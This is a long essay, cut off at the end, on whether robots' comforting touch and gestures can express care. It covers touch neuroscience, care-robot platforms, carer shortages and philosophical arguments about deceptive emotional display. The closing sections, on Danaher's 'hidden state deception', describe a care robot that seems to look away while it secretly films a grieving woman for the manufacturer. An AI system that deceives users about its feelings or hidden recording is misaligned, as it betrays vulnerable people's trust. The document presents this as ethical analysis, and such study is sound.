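# Comforting touch and gesture by robots: whether they can express care, and the risks

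## What a comforting act by a robot is, and why touch comforts people

A comforting act by a robot is a touch, gesture or offered object meant to ease someone's distress. If a person is crying, for example, the robot might hold out a tissue, open its arms, or put a hand on the person's shoulder. The intention to comfort may come from the designer who programmed the act or from a person operating the robot, rather than from the robot itself.

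Engineers have been building robots that pat, stroke, hug and hold hands for more than twenty years, mostly for laboratories, hospitals and care homes. Psychologists have tested how people respond to them. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that feels nothing should make such gestures, a question that has become more practical now that care homes in Japan and China are trying out humanoid robots.

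Kind words alone fall outside the definition, though robots often speak while they touch. Handing someone a tissue is a borderline case. In *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, Howcroft, Giannaccini and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven robot systems that combine talk with touch, and left out any contact that served only to hand something over. That rule makes sense for a robot passing a cup, but a person in tears can take the offer of a tissue as a sign that their crying has been noticed.

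### What the touch is for, and who begins it

Nursing researchers distinguish between instrumental and affective touch. Instrumental touch is needed for a practical task, such as dressing a wound or washing an arm. Affective touch isn't needed for any task and is meant to convey feeling or reassurance. Chen, King and colleagues (2013) applied this distinction to robots in *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context*. In one set of 165 nurse–patient encounters that they cite, observers saw instrumental touch in 78% and affective touch in 42%, so at least a fifth of the encounters included both.

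An onlooker cannot always tell a comforting touch from a practical one by the movement. Chen and colleagues had a robot slide a towel-covered paddle along people's forearms at the same speed and pressure every time. The robot told some participants that it was cleaning the arm and others that it was comforting them, and the stated purpose alone changed how they responded.

It also matters who starts the touch. Touch is robot-initiated when the robot makes contact first, such as by putting a hand on someone's shoulder, and user-initiated when the person does, such as by stroking a robot seal. Chen and colleagues add a cooperative case, the handshake, where both reach out. A robot that opens its arms and waits is harder to classify, because the robot invites the touch but the person makes contact. According to *Nonverbal Cues in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people may see a robot that starts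 touching them as an intruder or even an aggressor, while a robot that responds to their own touch could build intimacy.

### How human touch comforts

Some of the comfort of touch begins in the skin. Fast nerve fibres carry the details of shape and texture that people need for handling objects. Hairy skin also contains C-tactile fibres, which conduct signals at only about a metre per second and respond best to slow, gentle stroking at skin temperature. The best stroking speeds are 1 to 10 centimetres per second, which *CT-optimized skin stroking delivered by hand or robot is comparable* describes as roughly the speed of a caress. *Feel-Good Requirements*, a paper on touch for assistive robots, puts the light contact that excites these fibres at under 5 millinewtons, about the weight of half a gram.

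People's ratings follow a similar pattern. Sailer, Hausmann and Croy (2020), in *Pleasantness Only?*, report that when people are stroked at speeds from 0.1 to 30 centimetres per second, they typically like about 3 best and rate slower and faster strokes lower. In work by Ackerley and colleagues, summarised in *Somatic influences on subjective well-being and affective disorders*, the fibres fired more for a probe at 32 °C, the normal temperature of skin, than for one at 18 °C or 42 °C, and people found the 32 °C stroke more pleasant. This is a problem for robots whose hands are cooler than skin. In one experiment described by Howcroft and colleagues, the robot's plastic hand was at room temperature, about 20 °C.

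Signals from C-tactile fibres reach the posterior insula, a brain area involved in bodily feeling and emotion, and slow stroking tends to lower the heart rate. But the evidence suggests that a warm hand and the right stroking speed are not enough to make a robot's touch comforting. Sailer and colleagues note that the fibres' firing and the pleasantness of touch often go together, but not always. *Aβ-CT Affective Touch* (Case, Madian and colleagues, 2023) describes cancer patients in whom surgeons had destroyed the spinal pathway thought to carry all C-fibre signals. The operation dulled pain, temperature and itch, yet the patients still rated gentle touch as pleasant. Case and colleagues conclude that the faster A-fibres also contribute to the pleasantness of both stroking and deep pressure.

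Much ordinary comforting isn't stroking anyway. Bickmore, Fernando and colleagues, in *Empathic Touch by Relational Agents*, cite a study of critical-care nurses who used caring touch about twice an hour on average, mostly on patients' hands and together with words. A squeeze of the hand does little that C-tactile fibres are specialised for. (Some neuroscientists keep the term "affective touch" for slow stroking alone, which would exclude the hand squeeze, the pat and most hugs. The broader sense is the useful one for robots, and only two of the eleven systems in the review by Howcroft and colleagues aimed at the narrow one.)

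Several kinds of touch seem to help after a social hurt. In *Touch promotes emotional and autonomic recovery following virtual social exclusion*, Della Longa, Guglielminetti and colleagues (2026) had 67 young adolescents play a virtual ball game in which the other players left them out, then gave them either gentle touch or a sound. The touched group felt better and had lower heart rates. The researchers acknowledge that touch and sound differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the cause. Their earlier experiment with adults is more informative about the cause, because stroking, brushing and tapping all helped and only the condition without touch stood out.

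The rest of the effect depends on what the touch means to the person who receives it. Nine-month-old babies calm down when they believe a parent is stroking them, and the effect reverses when they believe it is a stranger. *The meaning of touch* (Krahé, Fotopoulou and colleagues, 2024) cites that finding and reports a survey in which 23,428 British adults imagined a hug or a slow caress and rated what it would convey. People who had a partner in mind gave higher ratings for love, desire and support than those thinking of someone else. People who tend to avoid closeness gave lower ratings for the positive meanings generally. The touch was imaginary and respondents chose whom to think of, so the survey is better evidence of what people expect from touch than of whether it relieves them.

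According to related work cited in *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot* (Ren, Eldardeer and colleagues, 2026), people let someone touch more of their body the closer they feel to that person, and the same sensation can come across as caring or invasive. Trust also matters. In *To Touch or to Talk*, 199 people judged comics in which one friend comforted another by touch or by words, and the comforter's trustworthiness affected their judgements.

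Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis* of what touch does for people's health, pooled 137 studies and found that adults benefited as much from the touch of a health professional as from that of someone they knew. So a close relationship is not necessary. But most of those studies tested massage, and people understand a massage therapist's role. A robot that puts its hand on a crying person's shoulder is not a friend, and so far it has no accepted professional role either.

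### Three senses of "expressing care"

If a robot puts its hand on a person's shoulder, whether it has expressed care depends on what "expressing care" means. Writers on the subject use the phrase in at least three ways.

Expressing care can mean showing an inner state. A friend's hand on a crying person's shoulder expresses care because the friend minds that the person is crying. Lancaster (2019), in *The robotic touch*, calls this emotional care and separates it from practical care, which is looking after someone. A person can care emotionally for a grown sister without looking after her, or look after a son's pet tarantula without minding if it dies. Lancaster assumes that today's robots have no emotions, so in this sense their gestures express nothing. Meacham and Studley, in *Care is in the Air*, set out the usual argument: caring relations require emotional relations, emotional relations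 require inner states, and machines have none.

Saying that a robot's act expresses care can mean that the recipient reads the act as caring. Experimenters can measure this by asking people how caring the robot seemed. Lancaster thinks this is enough. Nurses sometimes fake compassion and their patients still feel well looked after, so on this view a robot's convincing imitation will do as well.

Meacham and Studley argue that nobody has direct access to another person's feelings, yet people have caring relations with one another and with animals, so care must lie in the movements that pass between them. At a minimum, they say, the carer's movements must show attention to signs of vulnerability, respond to them suitably, and give reason to expect more of the same. Lancaster holds that the robot simulates emotional care and that the simulation is enough, whereas Meacham and Studley hold that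 the caring relation is real. Their test is also harder to pass than a questionnaire, because a robot that pats a shoulder once and then leaves might be rated well and still fail it. Critics reply that both positions excuse a deception.

Finally, the robot can relay somebody else's care. The clearest example is Huggable, a robotic teddy bear. MIT Media Lab's *Social Robotic Companion* presents it as, among other things, a stand-in for a parent on a business trip or a grandparent who lives far away. The relative sees and hears the child through the bear, talks through its speaker and moves its arms. The relative is the one who cares, and the bear is closer to a telephone than to a nurse. In a weaker version, a designer or ward manager sets a robot to offer tissues to anyone in tears. That person may well care about patients in general but will probably never learn that a particular patient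 was crying.

An act can easily fit one of these senses without fitting another. A child may believe that the bear itself is fond of her while her grandfather is moving its arms. Evidence that people rate a robot's touch as caring does not refute the criticism that the robot feels nothing.

### The robots

Much of the research uses small humanoid robots that laboratories already own. NAO is about 58 centimetres tall and has hard plastic hands. Pepper is about the height of a child, moves on wheels and has a tablet on its chest. Neither was designed for soft contact. Other researchers use industrial robot arms, which look nothing like a carer but can repeat a stroke exactly. One Japanese group fitted an arm with a heated surface and stroked people's backs at 5 centimetres per second, and another gave its arm a 3D-printed hand to stroke forearms.

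Plush and animal-like robots, such as PARO, LOVOT and Huggable, mostly invite touch instead of starting it. PARO is a furry robot seal that responds to petting with movement and soothing sounds. LOVOT is a soft companion robot for the home that communicates without words. With some of these robots, the person comforts the robot. *Feasibility of Embedded Photoplethysmography Sensing in Short-Duration Tactile Interactions With Pocket-Sized Robots* (2026) describes Purrble, a toy with a racing heartbeat that slows as a child soothes it.

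Hugging robots are rarer. The best known is HuggieBot. Its second version, described in *The Six Hug Commandments* (2021), has padded arms, an inflated torso and a camera that detects someone approaching, and it senses when the person wants to let go.

Full-size humanoids have only recently begun to enter care homes and households. Donut Robotics, a Tokyo start-up, and Charm Care, which runs private homes for older people, have been experimenting together since July 2026 and plan to start with a humanoid called cinnamon, according to a company press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). For *How large is China's companion robot market?*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) visited a Shenzhen nursing home where a humanoid leads residents in tai chi. People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reported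 that a Wuhan company had announced a free trial of 100 humanoids in ordinary households, to begin in the third quarter of 2026, with housework as the selling point. In June, ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) still called home robots that are both helpful and lifelike "mostly a pipe dream". None of the eleven systems that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed is a full-size humanoid, so what people know about comforting touch by robots comes from smaller, softer or more stationary ones.

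### Hidden operators and effect sizes

In many experiments, a hidden person runs the robot while the participant may believe it is acting alone, a method researchers call "Wizard of Oz". In the review by Howcroft and colleagues, a person directly controlled four of the eleven systems and triggered a scripted routine in another five. The exceptions were HuggieBot and EmoPus, an octopus-shaped prototype that its makers had not yet tried on users.

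Having a hidden operator control the robot is a reasonable way to find out how people respond to a well-timed hand on the shoulder. It doesn't test the hard part, which is noticing that someone is upset, judging whether they want to be touched and picking the moment. Good results therefore don't show that a robot could do this on its own. Remote operation doesn't have to be secret. For example, a child can know that her grandfather is controlling a robot bear.

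To compare results across studies, researchers use an effect size, often Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between the averages of two groups, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely individuals vary):

$$g = J\,\frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}, \qquad J \approx 1 - \frac{3}{4N - 9}$$

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two groups' averages, *SD* is the standard deviation pooled over both groups, *J* is a small correction for studies with few people, and *N* is the total number of people. If a comforted group averages 40 on an anxiety scale, a control group averages 45 and the standard deviation is 10, the effect is about half a standard deviation. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

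Packheiser and colleagues found an overall effect size of *g* = 0.52 for touch in adults. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the touch group did better than about 70% of people who got no touch. The researchers also found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, so the true effect may be smaller.

Small samples make any single *g* unreliable. With twenty people in each group, a measured effect of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from no benefit to a very large one. Robot experiments are often about this size. One of the NAO studies had 39 participants, and a test of a plush robot worn on the arm had 26.

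## The case for robots that comfort with touch and gesture

Some defenders of comforting robots point to shortages of carers and of touch. Others argue that a robot could comfort people in enough of the ways that humans do to be worth having. These arguments are mostly independent, so someone who rejects one can still accept another.

### Too little touch and too few carers

Many adults get little touch, or less than they want. Hajek, Sutin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,270 adults in Germany for *Beyond words* and found that 24.9% hugged nobody on an average day. Those people averaged 4.1 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 6, against 2.8 for people who hugged four or more others a day. The survey can't show that a lack of hugs causes loneliness, because lonely people presumably have fewer people to hug, and about half of those who hugged nobody were single. It also included nobody over 74,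 so it missed most of the people care robots are meant for.

Hasenack, Meijer and colleagues (2023), in *Longing for touch post-COVID-19*, asked two small Dutch groups whether they wanted more touch than they were getting. They counted anyone who scored above the midpoint of a 100-point scale as longing for touch. That included 80% of the 60 visitors to science festivals and 78% of the 55 women, many of them students, in the other group. Only 27% of the first group and 16% of the second longed for touch strongly, with scores above 75.

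For an older person who lives alone or in a care home, a paid carer may be the only person who touches them regularly, and paid carers are scarce. According to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, its members averaged 5 long-term care workers for every 100 people aged 65 and over in 2023, the same as in 2013. Norway had 13 and Greece 0.2. Recruiting is hard because the work is badly paid and wears people out. The OECD's *Ageing and long-term care* forecasts that demand for workers will outgrow supply. Colombo and Suzuki (2023) estimate that OECD countries will need 60% more workers by 2040, an increase of 13.5 million. Japan's Digital Agency, in its *Productivity Improvement Dashboard for Nursing Care Settings*, estimates that Japan alone will need about 570,000 more by then.

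The trend isn't the same everywhere. In England, the vacancy rate in adult social care fell to 6.2% in 2025/26, the lowest in a decade (Peart, 2026, *Social care vacancy rate falls to decade low but challenges ahead*). That is still about three times the rate in the wider economy, with around 96,000 posts empty on any given day.

A short-staffed care home must still wash and feed its residents, so it is likely to drop optional comforts such as sitting with a resident and holding her hand. If so, the alternative to a robot's touch is often no comforting touch, and even a modest benefit from the robot would be a gain.

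Robots are already going into these places, though few of them touch anyone to comfort them. The Shenzhen nursing home that Li and colleagues visited has used robots since 2019. One, a small walking robot called Wukong, listened to an elderly woman's story from her youth, summed up how she felt and offered a few words of comfort. Hospitals and care homes in France are testing conversational robots with people who have Alzheimer's disease, according to Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer's* (2026). In New Hampshire, ABC News found a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 reminding a man with dementia to eat, drink and exercise. His wife had turned to robots after struggling to find enough home care. In Japan, Charm Care is buying ¥300 million of shares in Donut Robotics, whose humanoid it has been trying out, APOC Wire reported.

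Robot pets, which care home residents stroke, are probably the closest thing to comforting robot touch in current use. The Conversation's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026) describes how West Berkshire Council in England has been trying them in its care homes.

Companies are also selling humanlike companions for the home. *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (Chang, 2026) describes the U1, which has silicone skin and what its maker calls emotional AI. A UBTech vice president told Li and colleagues that the company had taken more than 10,000 pre-orders. AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes the sales pitch that the robot "will love you unconditionally".

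This matters only if a robot can supply the kind of touch people are missing. Someone who hugs nobody may be missing a husband or a friend, and a robot's warm, padded arm may not help with that. Loneliness is a feeling that one's relationships fall short, as The Conversation points out, so a robot is unlikely to cure it just by being present.

Older people and carers also don't seem to put comfort first when they say what they want from robots. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reported a survey in which 104 older Koreans most wanted help with safety, such as checks while they use the bathroom. Of these, 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies, and 29.8% worried that fewer people would visit them. In a parallel survey, 115 nursing home workers most wanted help moving residents.

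Those answers suggest that robots could instead do the lifting, so that human carers have time to comfort people. There is some evidence that this is feasible. Stanford's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026) describes a study of about 860 Japanese nursing homes in which adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and made staff easier to keep. The study used regional differences in robot subsidies to test whether the robots caused these changes. The data are from 2017, the robots were mostly for lifting, mobility and monitoring, and all the extra jobs were non-regular ones, often part-time. The study doesn't show that staff spent the time they saved on comfort. But anyone who argues for comforting robots because carers are scarce has to explain why the robots shouldn't do the lifting instead.

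### What a gesture conveys, and what stillness conveys

Another argument for comforting robots would hold even if care homes had plenty of staff. People rarely comfort someone with words alone. They lean in or take a hand, and a person too upset to follow a sentence can still feel a hand on their arm. On this view, a care robot that is supposed to communicate concern needs some ability to touch and gesture too.

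The case for comforting touch and gesture is strongest for robots with humanlike bodies. People don't expect a speaker on a shelf to do more than talk. But a humanoid has arms and a face, and if it stands motionless beside someone who is crying, it may look as cold as a person who did the same. If so, its designer has no neutral option, and a small gesture, such as turning towards the person or holding out a tissue, could be less misleading than doing nothing.

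There is a hint of this in an early experiment with HuggieBot, a hugging robot. Ackerman, in *The Importance of Teaching Robots to Hug*, describes how Alexis Block and Katherine Kuchenbecker had 30 people each hug the robot twelve times, varying the length and tightness. People disliked the one-second hug most, even more than the one that continued for up to five seconds after they had tried to get away. Ackerman takes this to mean that a robot that seems not to want to hug you is worse than one that won't let go. That is a journalist's guess, and the volunteers weren't in distress. They may, for example, have disliked the one-second hug simply because it ended before they could settle into it.

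The same reasoning could also lead a designer to avoid humanlike robots altogether. Aaron Edsinger, whose company makes the Stretch robots, told ABC News that a humanoid sets people's expectations too high, and that a plain, practical-looking machine doesn't. Some people have likened his robot to a coat rack. A robot that looks like that isn't being cold if it stands still while someone cries, because its appearance doesn't lead people to expect comfort from it.

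The argument works only if people interpret a robot's movements and pauses roughly as they would a person's. If an upset person sees a motionless humanoid as switched off, its stillness conveys nothing, and a pat from it may convey nothing either.

In an interview with Ackerman, Block guessed that people like hugging robots partly because they know the robot isn't alive and won't judge them for wanting a long hug. Some participants who called themselves introverts said they preferred the robot to friends and relatives because it let go when they were ready. This defence attributes the robot's appeal to nobody being there, whereas the argument from gesture depends on people responding as if somebody were. A person might react in both ways at different moments, perhaps enjoying the privacy of a hug they asked for and minding when a robot ignores their tears. But a defender who uses both arguments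 should say when each applies.

### Comfort as part of the job

Suppose a nurse on a night shift finds a patient crying. She met him an hour ago and feels little for him, because she is tired and has nine other patients. She puts a hand on his arm, sits with him for a minute and moves on. The patient is better off, and no sensible ward manager would tell her not to comfort him this way unless she felt something.

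Lancaster's argument from nurses who fake compassion relies on cases like this one. But a robot never feels anything, whereas the nurse only feels little on this particular night, so defenders of comforting robots also have to claim that this difference doesn't make the patient worse off.

A tired nurse can comfort a patient without feeling any sympathy at the time, which shows that comfort doesn't need feeling on every occasion. The argument for robots needs the stronger claim that comfort comes from what the carer does and not from what the carer is able to feel. That claim is the weak point, because even a tired nurse knows what it is to be frightened in the dark. She decided to stop at this bed when she could have walked past it, and the patient can complain about her if she is rough or careless. Patients may also find professional comfort convincing because most nurses do care about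 their patients in general. If so, a nurse who is faking it is believed partly because the others are sincere.

### Appropriate rather than authentic

In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues against the demand that robots have real feelings. He splits the complaint that robots with artificial emotions deceive people into three claims: that the robot intends to deceive, that its emotions aren't real, and that it pretends to be a kind of thing it is not.

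He argues that today's robots can't intend to deceive anyone because they have no intentions. Their designers usually want people to accept the robots, and even deliberate illusion can be harmless, as when children watch a film about talking rabbits.

People happily respond to characters in films and games whose feelings are just as artificial as a robot's. Coeckelbergh argues that critics who compare people with robots can't simply assume that a genuine emotion must express an inner self. He says this is a fairly recent, Romantic idea about people, and some Eastern traditions of thought do without it.

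The objection that robots only pretend to care assumes a sharp line between what a robot really is and how it appears. Coeckelbergh, following Heidegger, doubts that anyone can draw this line from outside all human points of view. The robot appears as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion in the living room, and he sees no obvious reason to treat the first appearance as the true one. He also thinks it is paternalistic for philosophers to tell a contented user that her experience is an illusion.

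Coeckelbergh suggests that we judge a robot's emotional response by whether it is appropriate to the situation, not by whether it is authentic. Nobody can write down the criteria in advance, so people and robots would have to learn them case by case. By this standard, a robot that quietly offers a widow a tissue at a funeral responds appropriately and one that tells her to cheer up does not, although neither feels anything.

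He is more tentative than people who borrow the idea may realise. He calls it "more a speculation" than a conclusion, and advises designers who want people's trust to build robots that don't prompt accusations of deception. For now, he thinks robots should show emotions in a way that looks like an expression of inner feelings, which will alarm anyone who worries about deception. He also agrees with his opponents that it is a moral problem for a care home to use a robot to reduce human contact.

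Coeckelbergh accepts that a friendly manner is enough in many settings, and says that how deep a robot's emotions need to appear depends on how personal its job is. This supports the case for robots that greet visitors more than the case for robots that comfort people, since few jobs are more personal than responding to someone's tears.

His proposal fails if appropriateness depends on authenticity. A hand on the shoulder may be the right response to grief partly because the person offering it is sorry. If so, a robot's hand is inappropriate for the reason the critics gave. The proposal also needs a robot that can tell what situation it is in. UBTech told Li and colleagues that its system recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. But The Conversation cites a review which found that systems for reading emotion from faces did worst on older faces, which are the ones a care robot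 would mostly see.

### Carrying someone else's hug

These difficulties about feeling don't arise if the care comes from a person and the robot only delivers it. People already accept care from a distance through letters, flowers and phone calls, and a robot could add physical contact. In 2018 Block described to Ackerman how this might work. A mother goes online, chooses how long the hug should last, records a voice or video message and perhaps adds a pat on the back. Her son, a stressed student in another city, gets a code by text or email and scans it at a robot, which plays the message and hugs him. Block also had in mind families split between countries and nursing home residents whose relatives can't visit often.

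This was a plan, not a working service. Hardware can now do part of it. HuggieBot 2.0 has a screen for a face that can show a pre-recorded video message, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Robots already stand in for absent people in other ways. AFP's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes a 1.2-metre robot in an Italian hospital that can take the place of a doctor working remotely.

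Unlike a phone call, a recorded hug doesn't let the sender respond to what has just happened. The mother may record it on Sunday, and her son may scan the code on Thursday after failing an exam. She cares about him, but she isn't responding to the failed exam and may not know about it. A relative who operates a robot live, as with the Huggable bear, can respond to what is happening at the time.

The recipient also has to feel that the hug comes from the sender. A man who watches his daughter's message while a machine squeezes him may feel hugged by her, or he may feel that he is inside a machine watching a video. If so, the video alone would be just as good.

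## The case against: a gesture of care with no one who cares

When a robot delivers a hug that a mother recorded for her son, the hug expresses her care for him. But nobody sends the pat that a care-home robot gives a crying resident because its software has labelled her face as sad, and perhaps nobody will ever know that she was crying.

The philosophical objection to a robot's pat is roughly that the people who deploy the robot make someone feel better by giving her a false idea of whether anyone cares. When a friend puts a hand on a crying woman's shoulder, the hand conveys that the friend feels for her, and much of the comfort comes from that. A robot feels nothing, so its hand conveys something false. If it comforts her in the way a friend's hand would, it does so because she has taken it as a sign of sympathy.

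Defenders seldom dispute that today's robots feel nothing, but they argue that the comfort doesn't depend on a false belief, or that such a belief does no harm.

### Frailty, and the wish to be loved

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) set out the objection at length in *In the hands of machines?*, a paper on care for older people. They note that people who care for someone take their hand, stroke their brow or wipe away their tears. These gestures make sense, they argue, because human beings fall ill and die, and the person making the gesture knows this from her own life. Sometimes the only fitting response to a friend's suffering is to cry as well. A robot doesn't share these frailties, so on their view it cannot respond appropriately to them. If they are right, Coeckelbergh can't answer the objection by asking for appropriate responses instead of authentic ones.

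Sparrow and Sparrow conclude that anyone who feels cared for by a robot is deluded about what it offers. They count unconscious reactions to the robot's behaviour as delusion too, not just beliefs the person would say aloud.

One of their objections to the delusion, even if it makes people happier, is that people have a duty to see the world as it is, and that not meeting this duty is a minor moral failure. That seems harsh on a man sobbing at three in the morning, and a woman with advanced dementia can hardly fail in a duty she cannot carry out.

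Sparrow and Sparrow's other, better answer is that most people want to be loved, not merely to believe that they are. They appeal to the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives its user a convincing illusion of a much better life. They think most of us would refuse to swap our real lives for it, even though we might feel happier in the machine. A resident who feels loved by a robot is in a similar position, so she is happier but no better off. Sparrow and Sparrow go further and say that the robot harms her.

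Nozick's thought experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it concerns a whole life. A minute's comfort at night is more like taking a sleeping pill than like moving into his machine. A robot can't give the resident what she most wants, which is for someone to love her. But she loses nothing by accepting its pat unless it stops her from looking for love or stops other people from offering it.

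Sparrow and Sparrow allow in a footnote that a person with no illusions might enjoy a robot. They compare this to an interesting view from the window, which is better than no view but a poor substitute for human contact.

Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who has spent decades studying how people relate to machines, argues that simulated thinking might be a kind of thinking, but "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love" (quoted in Danaher's *Robot Betrayal*). A program that wins at chess has, in some sense, worked out the moves, but a program that displays tears hasn't been sad. Turkle objects that robots that cry or express concern trick people into thinking the relationship is mutual. In 2017 she wrote that robot companions offer children an illusion of friendship without its demands and may make it harder for them to learn empathy.

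### Deceiving people without meaning to

A designer might reply that PARO's makers wanted a soothing object that would remind people of a pet, and never tried to persuade anyone that it was a living seal.

A robot may be able to hold a patient's hand, but it cannot empathise (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2014, *Machines will spoon-feed us in our dotage, but can they care?*). In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue that a robot can deceive people about this even if nobody intended it to, because they focus on the person who ends up with the false belief. The viceroy butterfly, for example, has the markings of the monarch, which birds recognise as inedible, though no butterfly planned that. Some care homes give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia. Many residents come to believe that the doll is a real baby, and some try to feed it or offer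 to give up their own bed so that it can sleep, though the toy maker did not intend this.

On this account, a person can know she is dealing with a robot and still be deceived if its appearance and behaviour lead her to believe that it has emotions and cares about her.

The butterfly is a better example than the doll. Its markings persist because they fool birds, whereas the doll fools people by accident. A comforting robot could resemble either. If a company tries six gestures and keeps the one that makes customers feel most loved, the gesture survives for much the same reason as the butterfly's markings, and "nobody intended it" is a weak excuse. But if a patient decides that the hospital's delivery trolley is fond of her, it would be odd to say that anyone had deceived her.

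In *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (2017), Sorell and Draper set a stricter test for deception. As Sharkey and Sharkey describe it, deception requires someone to create a false belief intentionally, and a robot's design counts as deceptive only if it misleads people into thinking that the robot is a real human or animal. By this test PARO isn't deceptive, because it can comfort people who know that it isn't a seal. Sorell and Draper also think that deception by robots is wrong only when the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for the deceiver's own ends.

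Almost no existing robot would fail Sorell and Draper's test, because hardly anyone mistakes a small plastic robot such as NAO for a person. But a widow could know that the humanoid in her care home is a machine and still believe that it is sorry about her husband's death. She would be wrong about the one thing that would make its hand on her arm worth more to her than a warm cushion. The test does not detect this mistake, so it is a poor test for comforting robots, whatever its merits elsewhere.

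They are right about PARO, though. Someone can stroke the seal and calm down without any opinion about its feelings, so she has no false belief for Sharkey and Sharkey to object to.

Sharkey and Sharkey don't think all deception is wrong either. They compare some of it to placebos and white lies, and they accept evidence that robot pets can improve the well-being of vulnerable people. They judge a deception by its likely effects on the person and on society, whatever the motives behind it. The harms they have in mind come from emotional attachment and from people overestimating what a robot understands. A night manager who thinks the robot recognises distress might leave it to pat the hand of a resident who is crying because she has chest pain.

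They want manufacturers to prove their case, as drug companies must. They would ban the robots by default for babies, young children and vulnerable older people until there was convincing evidence of benefit. Their evidence of serious harm is indirect. For small children, they rely on reports from Romanian orphanages and on Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys raised by wire or cloth "mothers", and they call the risks speculative. On their view, then, a comforting robot that demonstrably helped people and did them no harm would be acceptable even if some of those people were mistaken about it.

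### Comfort without a false belief

Coghlan (2021) thinks a robot's gesture could comfort someone in the way a person's does, without her believing anything false, although his paper, *Robots and the Possibility of Humanistic Care*, begins with what robots can't do.

Coghlan takes from the neurologist Oliver Sacks an ideal that he calls humanistic care. The carer treats the sufferer as a fellow traveller, a unique person who is mortal as she is, and can convey this with a word, a look or a touch. The sufferer takes comfort from recognising it. Coghlan quotes a nurse who cared for Ebola patients in full protective clothing. Her patients couldn't see her face, she could touch them only with gloved hands, and she sometimes felt trapped inside the body of a robot.

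Coghlan argues that only living human beings can fully give this kind of care. Even a trained dog, which may well feel sympathy for a dying woman, can't do so because it can't convey that it understands her as a fellow mortal.

But Coghlan thinks that a robot could *express* humanistic care in a borrowed sense. He imagines a robot with a humanlike face and arms that notices when someone is low and hugs them, perhaps on a Covid ward where the staff are too exhausted or too covered in protective gear to do it. A jacket already on the market calms anxious people by squeezing them, but Coghlan says it works on the body alone. The robot's embrace would instead comfort the patient because it strongly evokes what an embrace means between people. Other people must be able to see that meaning too, so a pillow can't express anything just because a man vividly imagines that it is hugging him.

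Jennifer Parks, another philosopher, holds that a machine can satisfy someone's yearning for a pat on the hand only by deceiving them, because they want somebody to find them special. Robert Sparrow says much the same. Coghlan replies that the patient can respond to the vivid appearance of a kind of care that she knows comes from human life, without believing that the robot sympathises. He compares this to the comfort people find in a stream running over stones.

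The comparison with a stream is weak because a stream doesn't soothe people by seeming sorry for them. Fiction is closer, and Coeckelbergh uses it for the same purpose. But a woman watching a film has chosen to see a story about someone else, can see the edges of the screen, and can't be held by the characters. The robot puts its hand on her arm while she is crying about her own husband. Some people may be able to treat that as a performance and still take comfort from it. How many can do so while they are upset is an empirical question, and Coghlan agrees that only studies could show how people would react.

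(Other philosophers have tried to make robots respectable by treating ordinary friendship as a performance too, with help from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described everyday life in theatrical terms. Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, strongly disagrees that Goffman's work supports friendship with robots.)

### Danaher's three kinds of deception

Danaher, a legal philosopher, thinks that critics of deceptive robots run different complaints together. He separates them by what the robot gives a false impression of:

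- *The outside world.* A medical robot misleads a patient about his health so that he will buy treatment he doesn't need. Danaher sees nothing special here and would apply the rules that apply to people.
- *Inner states that the robot only appears to have.* A robot strokes someone's hand as if it were sorry for them. He calls this superficial state deception.
- *Abilities that the robot hides.* A robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on filming. He calls this hidden state deception.

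Turkle objects to robots' apparent feelings, but Danaher thinks that in most cases these aren't deceptive. He bases this on a view he calls ethical behaviourism. A woman can know her husband's love only through what he says and does, and she is entitled to rely on that. Danaher would judge robots by the same standard. He denies that whether something has flesh or a brain should override the evidence of its behaviour. He points out that some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue yet behave much like anyone else, and nobody calls their feelings fake. So if a robot consistently acts in every way as if it cares, people should respond as if it does. Danaher's claim is about what counts as good evidence of feelings, and he doesn't say that feelings are nothing more than behaviour.

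Danaher sets a demanding standard. He says that painted eyes shouldn't convince anyone that a robot can see, and that people should check whether its gaze follows them or whether it can describe their clothes. By the same reasoning, a robot that pats a shoulder and rolls away has given very little evidence of caring, and no one has yet built a robot that his full defence would cover. He would probably call the simpler robot's affection incomplete rather than false, which is a generous description of a scripted pat.

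The comparison to the husband has another problem. His tenderness is good evidence of love partly because nobody engineered it to look like love. When engineers choose a stroke because people rate it as caring, it will look caring whether or not the machine feels anything. Like an actor's tears on stage, it therefore tells the recipient very little about real feeling.

Danaher objects much more strongly to hidden abilities. He borrows an account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who contrasts thin relations, such as a sale between strangers, with thick ones, such as family and friendship. Shared memories and a sense of belonging hold thick relations together, and people in them owe each other loyalty. Betrayal destroys this bond. Danaher thinks some robots can enter thick relations, because companies sell them as companions and carers, and they share moments with people and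 react to them. He calls it betrayal when such a robot secretly works against its user.

### A robot that strokes a hand and records

Suppose that a humanoid in a care home strokes the hand of a woman whose sister has just died. It turns its face away while she cries, as if to be polite, but a camera in its chest keeps filming. The manufacturer later uses the footage to improve its emotion software.

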